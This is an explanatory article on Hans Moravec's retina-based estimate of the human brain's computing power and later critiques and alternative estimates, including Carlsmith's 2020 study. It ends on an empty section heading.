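# Moravec's comparison of computers with brains, and what doubling computing power says about machine intelligence

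## What did Moravec compare, and in what units?

From the 1970s to the 2000s, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that computers and nervous systems belong on a single scale of processing speed. The scale includes insects, mice, people and desktop computers. Moravec expected machines to gain an animal's abilities at about the time their computers matched that animal's processing speed. He put the idea most plainly in *Power and Presence* (1998), an online summary of one chapter of his book *Robot*, where he argued that growth in computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive.

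Engineers can measure a computer's speed, which had grown at a fairly regular rate for decades by the time Moravec wrote. If a brain also has a speed, extending that trend gives a rough date for when machines will be as able as people. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, counts Moravec's forecasts and those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the classic analyses of when AI will match human abilities.

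### The Stanford Cart

Moravec came to this view while trying to make a robot see. As a doctoral student at Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s, he worked on the Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table with a television camera and a radio link to the laboratory's main computer. Stanford mechanical engineers had built it in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how an operator on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon. Moravec wanted it to steer itself around obstacles using only the camera's pictures.

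Moravec's thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), describes a program that relied on stereo vision. The program picked out distinctive points in one picture, found the same points in a second picture taken from a slightly different position, and used how far each point had shifted to calculate its distance, since near things shift more than far ones. An early version used pictures taken from successive positions as the Cart rolled forward, and the calculation went wrong 10 to 20 per cent of the time, too often for a journey of dozens of steps. Moravec recalled that he was keeping some small lizards around then, and noticed that they swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He built a mechanism that slid the camera sideways in the same way, and the extra views solved the problem.

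The Cart now worked, but very slowly. It rolled a metre, then stopped for ten to fifteen minutes while the computer analysed the next set of pictures. An indoor course of 20 metres, with three or four swerves, took about five hours. Outdoors, the Cart steered around two obstacles and hit a third, partly because the shadows had moved while it waited. According to *Stanford Cart in 1979*, a page on Carnegie Mellon University's robotics website, this was the state of the art, and the computer did about one million calculations per second.

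That speed is 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, worked out what it meant for vision. On the laboratory's PDP-10 computer, a simple operation such as subtracting the local average from every point of a small, 256 by 256 point picture took at least ten seconds, even with tight hand-written code. The same operation on a picture of a million points would have taken 160 seconds. The human eye handles about ten such pictures a second, and the brain applies many operations to each.

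Moravec concluded that the computers were far too small for the job. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs.

Moravec restated the comparison several times. In 1976 he put computers at a millionth of the power of an intelligent nervous system and thought the gap could close in about ten years. His 1988 book *Mind Children* opened with the belief that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1988), and in it he put the requirement at ten trillion operations per second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, raised the figure to 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion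 instructions per second, and predicted cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, judged personal computers still 100,000 times too weak, with twenty or thirty years to go at the pace of the time.

### Instructions, FLOPs and neurons

An instruction is one elementary step of a computer's processor. Moravec likened the work it does to adding two ten-digit numbers. Later writers mostly count floating-point operations (FLOPs) instead. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in a format like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is how many a machine does per second.

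MIPS can't be converted exactly to FLOP/s, because machines differ in how much they do with each instruction. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a rule of thumb based on records of real computers, in which a machine's speed in millions of FLOP/s is about 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. By that rule, Moravec's 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a third of the figure from counting each instruction as one FLOP. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain itself.

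Neither unit describes anything a brain does. A neuron is a cell that sends and receives electrical and chemical signals. When its inputs push it past a threshold, it fires a brief electrical pulse, which travels to junctions called synapses and makes the next neurons more or less likely to fire. The human brain has around 100 billion neurons and at least a thousand times as many synapses. To give a brain a speed in MIPS, one has to say what would count as a computer doing the same work.

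Moravec compared computers with animals by behaviour, rating an animal by the smallest universal computer that could mimic what it does. The program need not represent the animal's cells. His 1998 figure allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He granted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. The figure instead assumes very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time.

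"Universal" in this definition means that the computer can run any program that fits in its memory. A special-purpose machine has one job wired into it, and Moravec thought a universal machine might need ten or more times the resources to do the same job. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that handled chess moves as fast as a universal computer of 3 million MIPS would, but for any other purpose it was a machine of about 1,000 MIPS.

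A person doing arithmetic step by step, as a computer does, carries out less than one instruction per second. Moravec's figure of 100 trillion instructions per second for the same brain is for seeing, moving and everything else that evolution has had a long time to improve. A speed for the brain therefore means little unless one names the task. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that the average computer of that time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

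Moravec's chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, because the numbers are so far apart. Each division is a factor of a thousand. An essay on the website of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, gives only the exponent of ten. It rates the early computer ENIAC at 3.7, the first type of Macintosh at 5.5, Deep Blue playing chess at 12.5, and a person with pencil and paper at about minus two.

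Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and rough estimates are more useful than they look. AI Impacts estimated that computing power per dollar grew tenfold in about four years. At that rate, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would shift the forecast by only about four years. The scale can also mislead, because two entries that sit close together on the chart may differ as much as a task that takes an hour and one that takes all day.

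Moravec's chart had a second axis, for memory. He could often ignore it because computers had long had roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he thought brains fitted the same ratio. Carlsmith is more cautious about measuring a machine by one number. His estimates in FLOP/s assume that memory and data transfer are adequate, and he warns that in practice these are often the real bottleneck.

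### Running a program and training one

Moravec's comparison concerns the computing speed needed to run a mind that already exists. Most modern AI programs must first be trained, which means a computer adjusts the program's internal settings over very many examples until it performs well. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a photograph. It uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

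Moravec distinguished early between training a program and running it. He expected factories to train robot programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, and then to copy the results into each machine. By the ResNet figures, a robot's own computer that needed a tenth of a second per picture would take about three years to do the training, while a computer a thousand times faster would finish in a little over a day. A forecast that counts only the speed needed to run a program leaves out the computing needed to train it.

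### Three claims

Moravec's argument combines three claims, each of which needs evidence of its own.

(a) A brain's work has an equivalent computing speed, which is the number of instructions per second that would be enough, with suitable software, to do what the brain does.

(b) Equal speed brings equal ability. Once computers reach an animal's place on the scale, machines will soon do what the animal does.

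One can therefore use the doubling rate to extend the curve of computing power and find the year when it reaches the brain's speed.

One can accept that the brain has an equivalent computing speed and still reject the rest of Moravec's argument. Carlsmith comes close to this position. He thinks some attainable speed is probably enough to match the brain, but that the right software may be very hard to create. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in sight is made of steel. One could work out a number of bricks that would surely be enough, though not the smallest number possible, and still not know how to build the bridge.

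McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, disputed the link between speed and ability in the same year that Moravec first published it. He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers might reach that level if programmed well enough. If he was right on both counts, matching the brain's speed may be neither sufficient nor necessary for matching its abilities. He conceded that the shortest path to human-level intelligence might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

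McCarthy also proposed a test, based on the idea that a slow computer running the right program still gets the right answer but takes longer. He calculated from Moravec's own figures that the PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, about two days, and a newer model in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed was all that was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single image.

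This is a good objection, and it leaves Moravec with a weaker case. Nobody had the program to run for those two days, and finding it takes many trials, which are hopeless at two days each. His 1976 essay argues more generally that faster machines let researchers compare competing methods by experiment instead of having to reason from first principles. On this reading, faster computers don't supply the software, but they determine how quickly people find it. Moravec later called computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of the time, a claim about what was holding researchers back in the 1990s that could stop being true. In support of the claim, robots began to map offices and drive across countries in that decade, as their computers rose from 1 MIPS to 100 and beyond.

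Some problems remain unsolved even though computers are clearly fast enough to handle them. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, simulating the worm takes about a third of 1 MIPS, less than the PDP-10 offered. Yet Carlsmith reported that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. The example is not entirely fair to Moravec, whose rate applies to larger groups of neurons and to imitating behaviour by any means available. Still, an ordinary laptop is thousands of times faster than that rate requires, and biologists still don't know enough about what the worm's neurons do to simulate it faithfully. By 2020, a chip costing about $10,000 could reach 10^14 FLOP/s, at or above Moravec's figure for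 the human brain, but no program that year gave it the abilities of a person.

A curve of computing power can give the wrong date for capable machines even if ability does follow speed, because AI researchers may not be using the computers on the curve. Moravec found that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, while the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Researchers in the mid-1960s used machines that cost $10 million. By the late 1980s they used $10,000 workstations of about the same speed, so the lower price had given them many more computers rather than faster ones. Someone in 1960 who predicted the growth of computing exactly, and was right that ability follows speed, would still have dated the first capable robots decades too early.

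Moravec reasoned that a robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. He therefore based his later forecasts on the computing power $1,000 would buy and paid little attention to the fastest machine in existence. Moravec (1999), in *Rise of the Robots*, expected robots with computers running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some two decades after he had expected hardware of that speed to become affordable.

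In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether AI progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful one that any AI researcher can get. If it depends on the median, Hanson asked, could one speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others? The power of these two machines can grow at very different rates, so a forecaster has to choose one before drawing a trend line.

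## How did he get from the eye to the whole brain?

Moravec based his figure of 100 million MIPS for the human brain on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is an outlying part of the brain that neuroscientists can study even in living animals. It finds edges and movement in a picture, which Moravec had spent years programming computers to do. He worked out how many instructions a computer would need to do this as fast as the retina does, then multiplied by how much larger the brain is. This method, called retina scaling, was the core of his estimates from the 1980s on.

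### The calculation of 1998

In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass signals to horizontal and bipolar cells, amacrine cells link the bipolar cells together, and ganglion cells collect the results. Each ganglion cell sends one fibre down the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Moravec took each fibre to report on one small patch of the image. It signals a difference in light across the patch, which marks an edge, or a change from one moment to the next, which marks motion. He put the rate at about ten reports a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to get one such report from a video picture. The rest is multiplication:

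- 1 million patches × 10 reports a second = 10 million reports a second
- 10 million reports × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of brain size to retina size = 100 million MIPS for the brain

The PDP-10 needed ten seconds to subtract the local average from a small picture of 65,536 points, an operation that brings out edges. At about one instruction per microsecond, that is some 150 instructions per point, so 100 instructions per point is a fair round number for tightly written code.

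The size ratio is less exact. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina would have to be only about half a centimetre on a side.

A year later he gave different dimensions. He now described the retina as about two centimetres across, but counted only the tenth of a millimetre of its thickness that holds the image-processing circuitry, leaving out the light sensors. He put the weight of this circuitry at 0.02 grams, so a 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times as heavy. A disc of those dimensions with the density of water would weigh more, about 0.03 grams.

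| What counts as the retina | Brain size ÷ retina size | Brain, in millions of MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's rounded ratio | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.02 grams of circuitry | 75,000 | 75 |
| Disc 2 cm across, 0.1 mm thick | 48,000 | 48 |
| 1 cm square, 0.5 mm thick | 30,000 | 30 |
| Disc 2 cm across, 0.5 mm thick | 9,500 | 10 |

Moravec's measurements therefore allow anything from 10 million to 100 million MIPS, and he rounded to the top of the range. His figure for the number of instructions per detection also varied. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he wrote that an edge or motion detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, but he still valued the retina at just over 1,000 MIPS. At 300 instructions per detection, the retina would be worth 3,000 MIPS. In the same paper, he called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation", to be used until something better came along. Errors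 of this size are tolerable in an estimate that aims only at the right order of magnitude, and some of them cancel.

### Two estimates from 1976

In his 1976 essay, Moravec estimated the computing power of the whole visual system in PDP-10s. He reckoned that the visual part of the cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation on an image, so the system could apply about a thousand operations to each picture. At ten pictures a second, each of a million points, it would perform 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so the visual system matched 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s.

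He then divided by ten, because a programmer can skip operations that a given picture doesn't need, and rounded the result to 100,000 machines. This estimate already assumed that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina.

The same passage shows how much the answer depends on the programming. In interpreted Lisp, a language that makes programs easier to write but slower to run, the job would take 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s. If engineers took the machines apart and rewired the components for this one purpose, they would need far fewer. In a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) suggested that the parts of a single PDP-10 might be enough. Matching the human visual system could therefore take anything from one PDP-10 to ten million, depending on how the machines are programmed and wired.

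Moravec also wanted a measure of processing power that did not depend on how a system works inside. He took one from information theory, in which an event carries more information the less predictable it is. A stationary rock does little computing, he reasoned, because anyone can predict its next state, while a thing that computes a lot changes state in complicated and unexpected ways. He defined its compute power (CP) as

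CP = Σ −p_i log2(p_i) / t_i

The sum runs over all the states the system could move to next, where p_i is the probability that it moves to state i and t_i is the expected time the move takes. The result is in bits per second. Without the division by time, the formula gives what Moravec called compute energy, in bits. If there are N possible next states, all equally likely and all taking the same time t, compute power is log2(N)/t. A device that jumps once a second to any of eight equally likely states has a compute power of 3 bits per second. A clockwork toy has a compute power of zero because its every move is certain.

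In one microsecond, Moravec's figure for the PDP-10's instruction time, the machine can carry out one of 2^5 kinds of instruction, using one of 2^4 accumulators (the processor's working registers) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That gives up to 2^27 next states, or 27 bits per microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. He reduced this figure because the order of instructions often makes no difference to the outcome. If order never mattered, all the possible orderings of a second's million instructions would lead to the same state. There are 1,000,000 factorial orderings, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 18.5 million. Subtracting this from 27 million leaves 8.5 million bits per second.

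For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change once a millisecond. That allows 2^(40 billion) next states, or 40 billion bits per millisecond, which is 4 × 10^13 bits per second. This is nearly five million times the reduced figure for the PDP-10 and 1.5 million times the raw one. Moravec called the ratio about a million. He regarded this as a second way of deriving the gap he had found from vision, though the vision estimate covered only one part of the brain.

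Moravec's figure for the brain is far too high by his own formula. He treats firing and not firing as equally likely in every millisecond, which would mean about 500 pulses a second from each neuron. Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy uses an average of 0.1 to 1 pulse a second. At one pulse a second, the probability of firing in a given millisecond is 0.001, and the full formula gives each neuron about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000. The total for the whole brain is then about 5 × 10^11 bits per second, almost ninety times lower than Moravec's figure. Moravec did say that the short formula gives an upper bound, and his PDP-10 figure was also an upper bound, since ordinary programs use the machine much less efficiently.

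A bigger difficulty is that he counted parts in the brain but instructions in the computer. He himself noted that if one counts the PDP-10's components as he counted neurons, 100,000 devices that switch in 100 nanoseconds come to 10^12 bits per second. The brain's lead over the PDP-10 is then a factor of 40. Most of the millionfold gap arose because a general-purpose computer uses a great many components to carry out one instruction at a time. His estimates of energy efficiency also suggest this, since he rated a common logic gate about a hundred times worse than a neuron, but the complete PDP-10 ten billion times worse than the brain.

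It is also unclear whether unpredictability is computation at all. Forty billion coins, each tossed once a millisecond, would have the same compute power that Moravec gave the brain. A program that works out the digits of pi would have none for an observer who already knew the digits. Moravec accepted that on this definition the amount of computing is "in the mind of the beholder". The retina gives a better measure because we can ask what a computer needs to produce the same useful result.

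### From neurons to volume

Moravec recalled in 2004 how he had reached his later figures. In the mid-1980s, while preparing *Mind Children*, he compared what the retina does with similar steps in computer vision and estimated that the retina's work was equivalent to a billion operations a second. He scaled this up to the whole brain by neuron count and got 10 trillion (10^13). For *Robot* in the 1990s, he kept the retina estimate but scaled it by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion (10^14).

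Moravec's change of method made a larger difference than the tenfold increase in his estimate suggests. In 1988, and again in 1991, he equated the brain with 10,000 retinas. The 1998 paper gives 100 billion neurons for the brain and 100 million for the retina, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by that ratio would have given 1 million MIPS, so using volume instead of neuron counts raised the result by a factor of 100. The published estimate rose only tenfold because the 1988 ratio was already ten times higher than these neuron counts support.

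If a retina has 100 million neurons and runs at 1,000 MIPS, each neuron accounts for 10 instructions a second. Moravec's estimate for the whole brain comes to 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. So when he assumed that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much as a cubic millimetre of retina, he also assumed that the average brain neuron does a hundred times as much as the average retinal one.

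He justified this by arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same amount of material and energy. Natural selection should therefore maximize the computation in a given volume, whatever the number of cells. A large neuron with ten thousand synapses might well do as much computation as 50 small ones with 50 synapses each.

The choice between neuron count and volume makes a large difference for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. It contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons in about 10 per cent of its mass, according to the Open Philanthropy study. Most of these neurons are tiny and have few synapses, which supports Moravec's view that a neuron is a poor unit. That doesn't make volume a good unit, because brain tissue also contains supporting cells and the long fibres that carry signals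 from place to place.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in 1989, using only neuron counts to scale from the retina to the brain. He assumed that each ganglion cell needs 100 additions per result and produces 100 results a second, ten times Moravec's rate, which gave 10^10 operations a second for the retina. Published estimates of the brain's neurons ranged from 10^10 to 10^12, or 100 to 10,000 times the number in the retina, so he put the brain at 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. Merkle saw good agreement with Moravec, but the top of his range is 100 times the bottom, and his higher figure for the retina offsets a lower brain-to-retina ratio.

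### What the calculation assumes

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gives the right answer only if edge and motion detection make up nearly all of the retina's work, the vision program does the same work efficiently, and the rest of the brain does as much computation for its size as the retina does. Research since 1998 bears most directly on the first condition.

Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch (2022), in *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes*, note that the vast majority of laboratory studies of the retina used simple stimuli (spots of light, gratings or light over the whole visual field). Such stimuli can make a ganglion cell look like a plain edge detector even when it responds in more complicated ways to natural scenes. Biologists have also found circuits that do more than detect edges, such as a network in the mouse retina that registers the front edge of a moving object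 at nearly the same place whatever the object's speed.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister, who studies the retina at the California Institute of Technology, said that it probably has a hundred cell types, whereas Moravec had distinguished five broad kinds of neuron. The retina adjusts to the brightness and statistics of its surroundings over seconds to many minutes. Its immediate response works on a scale of ten milliseconds, but Moravec allowed a tenth of a second for each image. Moravec knew he was leaving something out, since his 1976 essay mentions special operators that detect faster flicker. At 100 images a second, his method would put the retina at 10,000 MIPS and the whole brain at a billion.

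These omissions all make Moravec's figure too low, but perhaps not by much. Meister told Open Philanthropy that fairly compact models, which treat each neuron as a single point, explain about 80 per cent of the variation in the retina's responses to natural scenes. A model with only three variables captures adaptation to light about equally well, and he expected adaptation to add little to the total computing. *The Standard Model of the Retina*, an abstract for a seminar by Meister, describes a consensus account of the retina into which most new findings fit.

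Even a compact model of every cell can require a lot of computation. One widely used model of a firing neuron takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond. Applied to 100 million retinal neurons, it would take 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a thousand times Moravec's value for the retina. Meister thought that less than a model of every cell would be enough, because the retina is so regular that a program can handle whole populations of cells at once. Moravec's program goes much further, replacing everything between the light sensors and the optic nerve with 100 instructions per report. In a piece for the website Edge, Moravec acknowledged that he was assuming imitation at the level of edge detectors, and that imitating the retina in finer detail would raise the requirement, "maybe a lot".

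That leaves open whether the 100 instructions are a true equivalent. Moravec judged the two jobs to be alike by comparing what neuroscientists said the retina does with what his own programs did. A stricter test is whether a program, given the same images as a retina, predicts the signals that the ganglion cells send. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) discusses models of this sort, which Baccus and his collaborators at Stanford build from artificial neural networks. Some of these models need a great deal of computing and point to higher estimates for the brain, though Carlsmith gave them little weight. A network that predicts a cell's signals well may use more computing than is needed to produce them. Moravec's value for the brain could also be too high, because it would halve if a programmer found a method that needed half as many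 instructions.

The assumption about density drew the most criticism at the time. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg called using the retina as a yardstick for the brain "very uncertain". The retina is highly optimised and built to a fairly fixed pattern. It also has to be flat, which puts its cells further apart, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power.

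Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical of brain tissue and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He thought his figure for the brain could be too high, because vision matters so much to survival, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary brain tissue. He thought the figure could also be too low, because evolution had more freedom in tissue that doesn't have to be transparent and may have found better designs there.

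Meister's view is closer to Moravec's than to Sandberg's. He doesn't think the retina is especially simple compared with other neural circuits, and he was sympathetic to scaling up from it to get an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. One reason to expect the true requirement to be lower is that synapses are noisy. The brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single quantity, probably because one neuron can't do it reliably, and a silicon chip doesn't need this redundancy. But the retina probably changes less with experience than other circuits do. Researchers have looked for more advanced kinds of learning in it, such as the storage of images, and haven't found them. An estimate scaled up from the retina therefore includes very little of the computing that the rest of the brain uses for learning.

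Sandberg also objected to the size ratio, writing that the volumes of such different tissues are not comparable and that one should count neurons instead. With 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by this smaller ratio gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS for the brain, so on Sandberg's numbers Moravec's estimate is one or two orders of magnitude too large. Moravec defended the use of volume in his reply and didn't mention the error. Once corrected, the objection implies that computers would match the brain sooner, although Sandberg's own estimate, based on the connections between groups of cortical cells, was a hundred times higher than Moravec's.

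He also objected to using MIPS as the unit, because a MIPS rating depends on the test program and the processor's design, and so may be of little use for comparing very different systems. He added that this matters less when the estimate is only good to an order of magnitude. Moravec answered that he took his ratings from standard sets of test programs, which usually agree to better than a factor of two. That answers the objection for comparisons between computers, but the difficulty in comparing a computer with a brain is deciding which program counts as doing the same work, and no set of test programs can help with that.

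In the same reply, Moravec rejected counting the switching events of neurons, because the relation between switching and useful results varies so much with a system's structure. He wrote that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". This is a good argument for the retina method, and it counts equally against the information measure he had used in 1976.

### Deep Blue and the synapses

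One of Moravec's two checks on the figure of 100 million MIPS for the brain was Deep Blue's match with Kasparov. Deep Blue's computing power for chess was equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of that figure, yet the two players were nearly equal. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best human player ever, could use his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency on the strange problems of chess. He took the result as support for the retina calculation.

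Kasparov's efficiency was never measured. It comes from dividing Deep Blue's speed by Moravec's estimate for the brain, so it can't also confirm that estimate. If the brain were worth 10 million MIPS, his efficiency would be 30 per cent, and if it were worth a billion, 0.3 per cent, and neither figure is absurd. By Moravec's figures, a person's efficiency at arithmetic is below one part in 100 trillion. Efficiency at chess could be almost anywhere between that and full use of the brain.

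The match sets at most a lower limit on the brain's computing power. A brain capable of 1 million MIPS, the result of scaling by the neuron counts of 1998, would have had to work at three times its full capacity to do what Deep Blue did. This holds only if Kasparov needed as much computing as Deep Blue, and he chose his moves very differently, looking at far fewer positions. The version in Moravec's book (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*) has the same retina calculation without the chess comparison.

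Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, each of which can be in a number of distinguishable states. He supposed that each synapse stores one byte, which gives the brain 100 million megabytes. Computers usually have one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so a brain with that much memory should run at 100 million MIPS, the same figure he had got from the retina.

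This check is more independent, because the number of synapses comes from anatomy rather than from the retina or robot vision. The byte was a guess ("lets say one byte's worth"), although Sandberg thought experience with models of the brain supported it. A few bits more or less would hardly matter. The number of synapses is less certain, and Carlsmith's range goes up to ten times higher.

The weak point is the ratio of one megabyte to one MIPS. A computer with that ratio takes about a second to run through its whole memory. Moravec explained that customers maintain the ratio by considering whether their next dollar would do more good spent on speed or on memory. The first Macintosh, in 1984, had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, and seemed fast but could run only small programs. The last machine in the line had the same speed with four megabytes, and people found it intolerably slow.

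Moravec suggested that computers have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS because they have to keep pace with people. This explains why a useful computer should respond within about a second, but it gives no reason to think that a brain goes through all its synapses in a second. Moravec also listed machines that depart from the ratio for good reasons. Video processors have many MIPS for each megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras have many megabytes for each MIPS. He suspected that flying insects, which react faster than people, also have more MIPS than megabytes. At 10 million MIPS, his 1988 estimate, the brain would take ten seconds to go through its memory, and nothing known about brains rules that out.

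The memory check uses one byte per synapse and one instruction per second per byte, which amounts to one instruction per second per synapse. Meister suggested to Open Philanthropy that multiplying the number of synapses by the rate at which pulses arrive at them is roughly the right way to estimate the brain's computation. At one pulse a second and one instruction per pulse, this method also gives 10^14 instructions a second, without using the retina.

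## Do other methods give the same figure for the brain?

The most common alternative to scaling up from the retina is to count the signals that reach the brain's synapses. Carlsmith compared this method with three others in his 2020 study, for which he consulted more than thirty experts. One scales up from a part of the brain whose work machines can already do, as Moravec did. Another estimates how much computing the brain's energy supply could power, and the last compares how fast brains and computers move information.

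Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. Moravec's 100 million MIPS comes to between 3 × 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, depending on the conversion, so Carlsmith's central figure is ten to thirty times higher. The two figures are close for such rough calculations, but the methods behind Carlsmith's estimate give wide ranges.

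### Counting signals at synapses

This method, which Carlsmith calls mechanistic and trusts most, starts by multiplying three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × pulses reaching each synapse per second × operations per pulse

The simplest version, which assumes 10^14 synapses, one pulse a second and one operation per pulse, agreed with Moravec's figure. It treats a pulse as raising or lowering the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

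| Change to the simple version | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| None | 10^14 |
| 10^15 synapses | 10^15 |
| 0.1 pulses a second | 10^13 |
| 10 pulses a second | 10^15 |
| 100 pulses a second | 10^16 |
| 100 operations per pulse | 10^16 |
| One operation per synapse every millisecond, pulse or no pulse | 10^17 |

The number of synapses is uncertain because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 10^14 and 10^15.

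The average firing rate has been harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several early estimates used 100 as the average. Energy measurements make that very unlikely. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 pulses a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 a second would take more than the whole body uses. Electrode recordings can also overstate the average, because they tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 pulse a second, though some of the experts he spoke to used rates of up to 10.

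In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power at 10^17 operations a second. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10^17 before rounding. With one signal a second and one operation per signal, the same synapses would need only 5 × 10^14 operations a second, mostly because of the lower firing rate.

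Carlsmith found about ten estimates of this kind, ranging from 10^12 to 10^17. They differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate they assume. They all use nearly the same method, so if counting pulses is the wrong way to measure what a brain does, all of them are wrong.

The number of operations per pulse is harder to check, because it depends on which details of a synapse matter. After a pulse arrives, ions flow into the receiving cell at a rate that changes over about 20 milliseconds, and one engineer allowed 40 operations for tracking that rate. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 operations per pulse. Multiplying his three low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying his three high values gives 10^17.

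A model must also compute when each neuron fires. This can take substantial computing power even though synapses far outnumber neurons, because a typical synapse receives at most one pulse a second, while a program may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second or more. For 10^11 neurons, checking a bare threshold every 10 milliseconds takes 10^13 FLOP/s. The neuron model that takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond needs about 10^15 FLOP/s for all the neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a cell's membrane, needs about 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought it more detailed than necessary.

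He allowed another 1 to 100 operations per pulse for learning, and considered this one of the least certain parts of the estimate. In many artificial networks, a learning step takes about as much computation as running the network, so learning only doubles the total. Nobody knows whether the brain learns similarly. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, pores in neurons' membranes that greatly outnumber its synapses.

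The brain has other ways of sending signals. Glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons, respond to activity at synapses and can influence it. They are about as numerous as neurons, but one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Some chemical messengers spread slowly through whole groups of cells. Carlsmith judged that these mechanisms matter to what the brain does but would add little to the computing needed.

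His final range for the whole method was 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The separate parts all give about the same range, but he explains that he didn't analyse them independently. He started from one operation per pulse, then noted that an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover the complications he had considered.

### Scaling up from machines that see

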